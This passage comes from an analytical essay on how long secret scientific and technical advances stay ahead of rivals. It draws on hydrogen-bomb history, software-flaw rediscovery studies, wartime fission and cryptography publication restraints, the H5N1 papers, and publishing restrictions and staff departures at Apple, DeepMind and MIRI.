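These intervals overstate how long the central idea stayed secret, because each country also had to build and test a bomb. American scientists found the idea that worked in early 1951, and Soviet scientists found it around the spring of 1954.

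Most historians think that Soviet scientists worked out the decisive idea for their hydrogen bomb largely for themselves, despite possible leaks. Espionage seems to have contributed less to this bomb than to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Fuchs had passed on early American thinking about hydrogen bombs, but British police arrested him in February 1950, a year before the Americans found the approach that worked. Soviet scientists could also have learned from the fallout of American tests. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, mentions that the physicist John Wheeler lost classified documents on a train.

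Britain had sent scientists to wartime Los Alamos, so its designers knew the early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, though not the later ones. Chinese accounts credit the physicist Yu Min and his colleagues with finding a workable design in 1965 without foreign help. China tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first atomic test, faster than any other country.

France took more than eight years to make the same step. According to French participants, the engineer Michel Carayol proposed the right idea in early 1967, but his colleagues were not convinced. They took it up that autumn, after a senior British nuclear official privately indicated it was correct. Brief confirmation from someone who knew the answer may have saved them years, even though they already had the idea.

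None of these is a clean case of independent rediscovery. After 1952 every country knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, whereas Ellis's colleagues at GCHQ did not know whether public-key cryptography was possible, and some of them had thought the idea crazy.

### Bomb designs from open sources

Governments have also learned how much an outsider could work out from published material alone. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory hired two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design an atomic bomb without classified information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might get the bomb next. One of the physicists left and another newcomer replaced him.

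When the physicists wanted to test part of a design, they described the experiment they would run, and experienced designers told them what the result would have been. They finished in under three years, and the laboratory concluded their design was credible. The physicists later said officials had told them it would have worked.

So about 20 years after the first bomb, knowing how to design one was no longer much of a barrier. But the test was easier than a real programme. The physicists did not have to obtain nuclear material or build anything, and people who had done real experiments gave them accurate results for their simulated ones. They also knew from the start that the problem had a solution.

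Amateurs soon tried the same thing in public. Roebke mentions the many students who designed atomic bombs from unclassified documents, to the dismay of the authorities. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland explained the central secret of the hydrogen bomb in an article for a small magazine, *The Progressive*. He had pieced the secret together from encyclopedia articles and conversations with physicists. The government persuaded a judge to block publication in March, then dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

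The case also showed that the government had already declassified some of the secret by mistake. By this measure, the Americans had kept the central idea out of the open press for about 28 years, but four other governments had it long before the public did. Morland's article was only a description, and he had to publish corrections the next month. Nobody has shown that it helped anyone build a weapon.

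### Tacit knowledge

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that having only the idea of a weapon is still a long way from having the weapon. They interviewed dozens of designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, and suggested that a country that receives documents still has to reinvent much of the technology. If every experienced designer retired without training a successor, the world might partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons.

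They pointed to how long the Soviet Union and Britain took to build the bomb. The Soviet Union had detailed plans from Fuchs but needed four years after the war to test its first one. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took more than five years from the government's decision in January 1947. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years, with no earlier bomb to copy.

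Both countries also had to find uranium and build reactors, with war-damaged economies and less money than the Americans had spent. Tacit knowledge therefore only partly explains why they were slow, and better computers have since made some of it less necessary. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is strongest for weapons that someone has to manufacture and test, and it explains why the Nth Country Experiment doesn't show that two physicists could have armed a country.

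Tacit knowledge protects mathematics much less, because anyone with the right training can read Cocks's method and use it. But even a mathematical idea can be hard to put into practice. GCHQ's mathematicians had Ellis's concept for almost four years before Cocks heard it, while Diffie and Hellman needed only about two months after presenting their concept to put it into practice. Tacit knowledge probably protects a secret method for training an AI model less than it protects a bomb design, but more than it protects a theorem.

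### Software flaws

The best numbers on rediscovery come from computer security, where researchers sometimes keep a flaw secret so that they can exploit it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 such flaws that a private group had collected over 14 years, and checked how many had since become public. For a typical stock of secret flaws, outsiders had found less than 1% after 90 days and about 5.7% after a year.

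The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate. They studied more than 4,300 reported flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and the Android phone system, and found that a second person reported between 15% and 20% of them within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

The two studies measured different things. The RAND researchers could see a rediscovery only if it became public. They missed anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, so their figure is probably too low. The flaws they studied also came from a skilled team that wanted ones it could use for a long time, and may have been harder to find than most. Herr, Schneier and Morris mainly counted flaws in popular products whose makers invite reports and often pay for them. Many people search those products with similar tools, so they tend to find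 the same flaws.

The Android figures also show how fixing a flaw stops further rediscoveries from being counted. The share of flaws with a second discoverer rose from 13.9% after 60 days to 20% after 90, but was only slightly above 21% after 120. People could probably still find the flaws, but once the maker repairs one, nobody has a reason to report it again.

The rediscovery rate for a well-hidden flaw that took experts months to find may be closer to the rate for RAND's collection, while the rate for a flaw that anybody can find with a common tool will be closer to the rate for the Android flaws. Both studies came out before AI systems could search for flaws on a large scale, so today's rates are probably higher.

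### Estimating a lead

A simple formula shows why the number of searchers matters so much. Suppose *n* outside groups are capable of finding a secret, and each has the same constant chance rate *r* per year of doing so. In a short time Δ*t*, a single group fails to find it with probability 1 − *r*Δ*t*, and all *n* groups fail with probability (1 − *r*Δ*t*)ⁿ. Multiplying these probabilities over many short intervals gives the chance that the secret survives for *t* years:

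P(secret survives *t* years) = exp(−*nrt*)

The median lead is the time at which this probability reaches one half, or ln 2 ÷ (*nr*). For illustration, if *r* is 0.05, each group has slightly less than a 5% chance of finding the secret in its first year.

| Outside groups | Median lead | Chance of lasting 6 months | Chance of lasting 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 years | 98% | 82% |
| 3 | 4.6 years | 93% | 55% |
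| 10 | 1.4 years | 78% | 14% |

Anthropic and OpenAI need about six months to protect their own systems from the cryptographic weaknesses they found, and the wider change is due to take about four years. With ten capable groups searching, the companies would probably be protected before any group rediscovered the weaknesses, but most other people would not be.

The formula assumes that the groups search independently, but real groups read the same papers, hire from the same universities and often try the same approach. Suppose there are even odds that all ten are using a good approach, with a combined rate of 0.9 a year, or a poor one, with a combined rate of 0.1. The average is still 0.5, as in the table's last row, but the secret's chance of lasting four years rises from 14% to 35%. If it lasts that long, the odds are about 24 to 1 that the groups were using the poor approach. They may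 keep using it for years, until someone publishes an idea that leads them all to the good approach at once. For example, the Massachusetts group found RSA within a year of Diffie and Hellman's first paper on the general concept.

Groups that share nothing can also miss each other's results for a long time, because they come to work on different problems. Clancy cites the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on one problem for 20 years despite asking everyone in America who might have been able to help. After the Cold War, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

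The formula also assumes that anyone who finds the secret result will recognise it. If a group that finds it has only a one in five chance of recognising it, the median lead with ten groups rises from 1.4 years to almost seven. The French designers had the right idea for their hydrogen bomb but needed a hint to believe it. An organisation that announces a discovery while withholding the method gives outsiders a similar hint.

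## What happened when open researchers were asked to hold back results?

A secret laboratory can forbid its staff to publish, but nobody can forbid most university scientists to do so. Since 1939, colleagues or officials have asked them to hold back work on nuclear fission, cryptography and bird flu. The physicists at first failed to agree, then kept American fission research out of print for years. The cryptographers held back very little, and the flu researchers delayed publication by some months.

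### Szilard's appeal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would never work and suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

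In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. If each split, or fission, released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep such research secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction unlikely.

Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris was the only one outside Columbia doing the crucial experiment. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to him that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

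The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and finished writing it up on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual to establish priority, but the journals would delay printing them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

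Most of the people they approached agreed. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington said it would withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, John Tate, joined the effort. Niels Bohr also went along, although he doubted that scientists could keep important results from military experts.

Joliot-Curie refused. His group cabled that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. That work concerned a harmless side effect of fission, but a mistaken press release had made it look as if the Americans had published the main discovery first. The French later recalled that they also disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also thought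 they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

The Columbia group gave up withholding its results and published them. On 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany used it to alert their governments.

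Weart may be too generous in judging that the plan very nearly succeeded. German scientists already knew about fission and could probably have measured the neutrons themselves within months, so Joliot-Curie's agreement would at best have caused a short delay just before the war.

### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard held back his own paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also asked a government committee to consider extra pay for young physicists who were giving up publication before they had made a name. The committee did nothing, and an admiral who sat in on one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

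In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publishing it. A few weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the same process without realizing its relevance to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

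Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then set up a review committee under the National Research Council. Journal editors agreed to send it papers on fission before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, although it had no legal power over them. After the German army had defeated France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

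The recorded submission dates did protect priority. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes two letters that Glenn Seaborg and colleagues submitted to the *Physical Review* in January and March 1941, one of which McMillan also signed. The journal printed them in April 1946, and Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. Their priority was easy to protect because the work was already famous when the letters appeared, a plutonium bomb having destroyed Nagasaki. A physicist with a less famous result might have gained little from a five-year-old submission date.

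Nobody had settled when the journals would release the papers. In March 1946 Tate had a list of 18 and asked Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, whether to release them. Condon thought further delay would interfere with research, but wanted to check "every possible way" because the public was alarmed about spies. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee, replied that the papers belonged to their authors and that Tate was not legally obliged to consult anyone. Tolman still advised Tate to ask the army's declassification office.

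### The graphite measurement

The most famous claim for the fission ban concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few, so graphite might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but eventually kept the figure secret when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him to.

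German physicists chose heavy water instead of graphite, never got enough of it, and never built a working reactor. Galison treats this as a direct effect of the American ban. Weart says more cautiously that publishing Fermi's figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war. On the usual account, Walther Bothe measured graphite badly in January 1941, which led his colleagues to reject it. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research, still describes this experiment as having "profound consequences for the German program". If the usual account is right, Fermi's figure could have exposed Bothe's mistake.

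Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and disagreed. To test graphite, physicists on both sides let neutrons spread through it and measured the diffusion length *L*, which reflects how far the neutrons travelled before the graphite absorbed them. They then calculated

σₐ = 1 ÷ (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where σₐ measures how readily the graphite absorbs neutrons, σₛ how readily it scatters them, and *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume. Both sides used a value of σₛ that was about a fifth too low, so this formula made absorption look about 20% too high. Park and colleagues corrected the results:

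| Material | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor | 4.1 |
| Ordinary commercial American graphite | 5.5 |
| German graphite that Bothe tested | 7.7 |

Bothe's graphite really was worse, mainly because it contained more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. The Americans eventually made theirs from unusually pure Pennsylvania petroleum coke. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind. When the German army reviewed the reactor work in February 1942, it knew about the boron but considered purer graphite practically impossible to make.

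Fermi's secret figure for pure carbon was 3.0 millibarns, which was probably close to correct only because of other errors in the experiment. Werner Heisenberg had predicted the same figure for the German army in 1939. A published measurement would have carried more weight than a prediction, and might have led German physicists to suspect impurities sooner. But Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen detected the boron only a few months after Bothe's test. The shortage of pure carbon hindered Germany more than the missing measurement did, so Galison's claim is probably too strong.

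The secrecy also kept the figure from friendly scientists. Joliot-Curie's colleagues fled to England in 1940, still committed to heavy water, and British researchers followed their lead. The ban did not keep the idea behind Turner's paper from Germany for long. In July 1940 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, although he expected it to be neptunium.

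### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940, Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. *An Early History of Heavy Water* describes how Flerov, later serving in the air force near Voronezh, went to the local university library to see whether foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found that everyone he knew to be working on fission had stopped publishing. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one.

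The silence had therefore revealed what it was meant to hide, though it is less clear that this changed anything. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing a history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, doubted that Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. A spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Soviet intelligence also obtained the British scientists' report to their government that a bomb was feasible. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg also credit intelligence reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest. Flerov's letter might have mattered a great deal if the Soviet Union had had no spies.

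Breit's committee could not easily have prevented this. It allowed harmless papers to be published, but by 1942 many of the leading fission researchers had joined the bomb project and had little time to write papers.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium with papers on powerful new encryption methods. A member named Joseph Meyer warned the institute that presenting them might break arms export law. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the institute went ahead, although professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work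 and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

The government also used its legal powers over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied to patent an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device's principles secret from everyone except federal agents, or face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Newspapers reported widely on the protests that followed, and the government withdrew both orders in 1978. By then it had drawn far more attention to the inventions than a patent normally would.

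Inman then tried persuasion. In early 1979 he appealed publicly for a dialogue with academics, warning that unrestricted publication could damage national security. The next year he wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. He said publishing the probable results would harm national security and suggested that the two ask the NSA about funding instead. Landau notes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the dispute made the front page of the *New York Times*.

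The NSF funded both researchers. Adleman's grant required him to let the NSF review any results that might need classification, and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to that wording. It pointed out that it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after the institute and the NSF agreed on new terms.

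The American Council on Education, a universities' association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The committee's advice would not be binding either. Davida, the only member to vote against the plan, objected to any restraints and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

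By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA considered two of them sensitive. Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with how these cases ended, but doesn't say what the authors changed. The other 44 or so raised no security objection. Fewer than 100 cryptography papers appeared each year, so the reviewers probably saw a substantial share of the field. Submission was voluntary, however, so these figures don't include papers that authors chose not to send.

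The NSA reviewed manuscripts at the same time as the journals, so authors lost little time and no priority. The agency disliked this arrangement because a "blockbuster" paper might reach the public before it could object. The biggest such papers, on public-key cryptography, had already been published before the review system existed. They worried the NSA and repeated GCHQ's earlier secret work.

### The bird flu papers

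In 2011 Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, submitted papers showing that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. More than half of the few people known to have caught the virus had died. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal power over publication. In November the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before.

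The authors would still have had their names on papers in leading journals, but according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, they hated the idea, as did scientists who expected to be left out. The researchers did accept a pause in such experiments. Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu scientists announced it in January 2012 for 60 days and extended it to about a year.

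Someone also had to decide who could see the full papers. WGBH's *Scientific journals plan to publish contentious bird flu research* (2012) reports that US officials began to design a secure system for sharing them but soon ran into legal problems. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom of information laws made it impossible to set one up quickly. Board member Ken Berns said more bluntly in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on". Restricting the papers could also have damaged a new international agreement on sharing flu viruses and information. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where the virus had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a way of withholding the findings from them.

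That left the board to choose between full publication and none. In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu researchers, had called for full publication. On 30 March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further corrections. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority said that the revised papers did not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous viruses. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper was immediately dangerous and that the health benefits would take longer. Both sides saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people.

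New evidence and the lack of a workable alternative both influenced the vote, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Several members still preferred controlled access. One dissenter, the microbiologist David Relman, complained that there was too little time to assess new data. Michael Osterholm, another board member, said that the presentations favoured publication. Some observers also questioned whether the board could judge the NIH's own projects impartially when the agency managed the board and funded research by its members.

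*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. The Dutch government used export controls to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised manuscript, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported. The government then granted a licence, and *Science* published the paper in June. The dispute delayed the papers by about half a year. It also led the US government to require funding agencies to look for dangerous projects earlier. In 2006 an expert panel had recommended research into how bird flu might start to spread between people, and one member recalled that the risk of misuse "didn't really surface". Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta before the board saw the manuscript.

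### Conditions for voluntary restraint

The war was probably the main reason the fission review worked. Breit's procedure resembled the one Weisskopf had proposed in 1939, but by June 1940 American physicists were much more afraid of Germany. The flu researchers had no common enemy, and many cryptographers were more worried about the NSA than about foreign governments.

An agreement to withhold results is also easier to keep if few groups can do the work. If each group has an independent 90% chance of keeping the agreement, two groups will both keep it 81% of the time, but 20 groups will all keep it only 12% of the time. Groups also react to each other, as Columbia did when it published after the French refused to hold back. Szilard thought Columbia should have kept withholding its results, because it would then have known Joliot-Curie's results while he did not know theirs. Fear of that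 disadvantage might have persuaded the French to agree, but few scientists will let a rival publish first in the hope that this works. A handful of AI companies could reach an agreement more easily than a whole academic field, as long as nobody else can do the same research.

Reviewers also need to know what to look for. Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually easy to review because it had only a few dozen researchers, few papers that caused concern, and an agency, the NSA, that used the subject every day. Few other fields had such a competent reviewer. Even a competent reviewer can act too late if researchers have already disclosed their findings at a conference.

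A dated submission is an easy way to protect priority, but it does little for a junior researcher who needs a job before the journal prints the paper. Szilard hoped to solve this problem with extra pay. Letting such researchers publish other work would help them more and make it harder for someone like Flerov to notice that they were holding back results.

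## What has withholding done to staff and research at AI organisations?

Most of the evidence on how AI researchers react to limits on publishing comes from Apple, Google DeepMind and a small Californian nonprofit, and only the nonprofit limited publishing for safety reasons.

### Apple's ban on publishing

Until December 2016 Apple did not let its AI researchers publish, because it wanted to keep future products secret. Bloomberg investigated the effects in 2015. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*, the company had produced no AI papers by then. It told its AI staff to lock their offices whenever they left, and kept them from knowing what similar teams in the company were doing. 9to5Mac's *Apple's artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015) quotes Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto,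 who said Apple's people were "completely out of the loop".

Bloomberg also reported that secrecy might be scaring off recruits. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, agreed that it could stop Apple from hiring the best people, according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*. LeCun had an interest in saying so, because he was competing with Apple for those people. Apple was hiring dozens of AI staff at the time, so it could evidently fill its posts, and the complaint was about the quality of its recruits. Sauermann and Roach's surveys of young scientists are consistent with that complaint, since those who rated themselves most able wanted the most money to give up publishing.

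Apple's next move is better evidence than its critics' comments. In December 2016 its director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at a conference in Barcelona that the company would start to publish. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reports that the aim was to attract and retain talent. The first paper, on using computer-generated pictures to train image recognition, came out later that month. *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (Reisinger, 2016) notes that Apple did not explain how it would decide what to keep secret. Still, a company famous for secrecy is unlikely to have relaxed it unless managers thought the ban was driving recruits away.

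In 2016, Apple was unusual in restricting what its researchers could publish. Google and Facebook let theirs publish, so researchers who disliked Apple's rules could work there instead. Ten years later, researchers who want to publish their best methods for improving AI have far fewer places to work.

### DeepMind's embargo

DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014, attracted academics by offering them research careers without the usual commercial pressure. "The early premise was that you'd only be researching," one person told the technology news site Sifted. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, by one startup's count.

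In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the newspaper, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind could now hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that it blocked some papers altogether. Researchers also said the company had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models or in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

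Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats a DeepMind researcher's remark: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Google published that paper in 2017, and its rivals used it to build their own products. A former colleague complained that DeepMind had come to care more about products than about releasing results for the public good. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

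According to these accounts, DeepMind withheld research to protect its business rather than to prevent harm. Researchers may resent that more than a ban on publishing something dangerous, so their complaints may not reflect how they would react to restrictions adopted for safety.

### Zeki's figures on who left

More than a year later, the British company Zeki Data measured how many researchers the leading AI companies were gaining and losing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff. For each company, it divided the number of people who arrived by the number who left.

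About 12 people joined DeepMind for each person who left in the second quarter of 2023, but this ratio fell to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that DeepMind's decline coincided with its tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for people who cared about research. Zeki sells this kind of analysis, and a press release advertised its data as a way to predict which companies will innovate (Zeki Data, 2025), so it has some interest in treating staff moves as important.

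The ratios are easy to misread because they depend on hiring as well as on departures. A company with 1,000 researchers that loses 100 in a year has a ratio of 2 if it hires 200 people and 22 if it hires 2,200. Zeki also estimated how fast each company's research and engineering staff had grown. Because growth equals arrivals minus departures, the two figures together give a rough departure rate:

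departures = growth ÷ (ratio − 1)

| Company | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in staff | Implied yearly departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 21% |
| DeepMind | 2 | 27% | 27% |

The last column shows departures as a share of staff at the start of the year. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios come from different periods. If DeepMind grew by 15% in the past year, its implied departure rate would be 15%, which is lower than OpenAI's. So DeepMind may not have been losing people faster than OpenAI.

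Departures from DeepMind probably did increase. The same calculation for 2023 gives a departure rate of 2% to 3% a year, about as low as at the weapons laboratories. But Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023. If Zeki counted Brain's staff as new arrivals, the ratio of 12 was too high.

Zeki also found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialised in large language models and related systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. This seems to support the link with publishing, because the embargo applied to generative AI. But the number of these specialists at DeepMind probably grew, even though their share of the staff may have shrunk and Zeki called the difference a net loss. If two people joined for every one who left, DeepMind hired about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. They are also the people rivals pay the most to hire,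 which could explain their higher share among leavers without the embargo.

### Did they leave because of the embargo?

Many of those who left joined companies that also withhold their methods. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training method in its 2023 technical report. Anthropic has published similarly little about how it trains Claude. Researchers who wanted above all to publish new ways of making AI more capable would have had little reason to choose either company.

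The embargo could still have contributed to the departures. Employers that let Stern's biologists publish offered them lower pay, and some of DeepMind's researchers may also have accepted lower pay because they valued its openness. Once DeepMind became less open, they would have had less reason to turn down a better offer from a company that was just as secretive. This would explain why researchers left and where they went, but so would several other causes.

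Money is the most obvious reason people left DeepMind. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. They did not list the publication rules as a reason. Google had already started giving some researchers stock that they could cash in sooner (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*).

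Pay does not explain everyone's decision. In June 2026 John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic. Kahn had interviewed Jumper many times and doubted that he would go unless he saw better scientific opportunities there. DeepMind had been moving people away from the science that made it famous. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold's second version have left, and the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the team within a year, some of them to its Gemini models. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". That change began well before the *Financial Times* reported the embargo.

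Anthropic's mission may help it keep staff. Fortune reported in August 2025 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said staff were turning down $100 million offers from Meta even though Anthropic was not matching them. Amodei had an incentive to credit the mission, and staff may also have stayed because they held shares in a company whose value was rising fast. Computing resources are a less likely explanation, because people left DeepMind despite its access to Google's enormous supply.

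Freedom to publish safety research could also attract people. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal about understanding and controlling AI models but keep their training methods secret. Similarly, people in secret jobs at Livermore or the Heilbronn Institute could publish other work under their own names. But DeepMind also publishes safety research, and nobody has measured how many people moved for the freedom to publish it.

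Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes growing frustration among some DeepMind staff in London over legally binding limits on what they may say in public. Some contracts banned criticism of the company for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google said it did not apply the ban to former employees and had changed the contracts it offers new staff, but researchers want it to change the old ones too.

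DeepMind has also made it harder to leave. Some of its British contracts bar people from joining a competitor for six months or a year after they resign, though it keeps paying them during that time. "That's forever in AI," a former employee said, in a report quoted by TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google said its contracts were in line with the market and that it used these clauses selectively. California does not enforce them, and some researchers in Britain considered moving there to escape them. The clauses also make Zeki's data harder to interpret. Someone who resigned in early 2025 might not have appeared at a rival until 2026, so a rise in departures could reflect resignations from a year earlier.

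### Secrecy for safety at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studied alignment, the problem of making advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and has since drafted an international treaty to restrict AI development. In November 2018 it made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

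Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update*. He worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and illustrated this concern with two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the error in a calculation could be, which makes results more reliable but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but researchers relied on it to invent systems that can. Soares did not think MIRI could tell in advance which kind of idea it would find.

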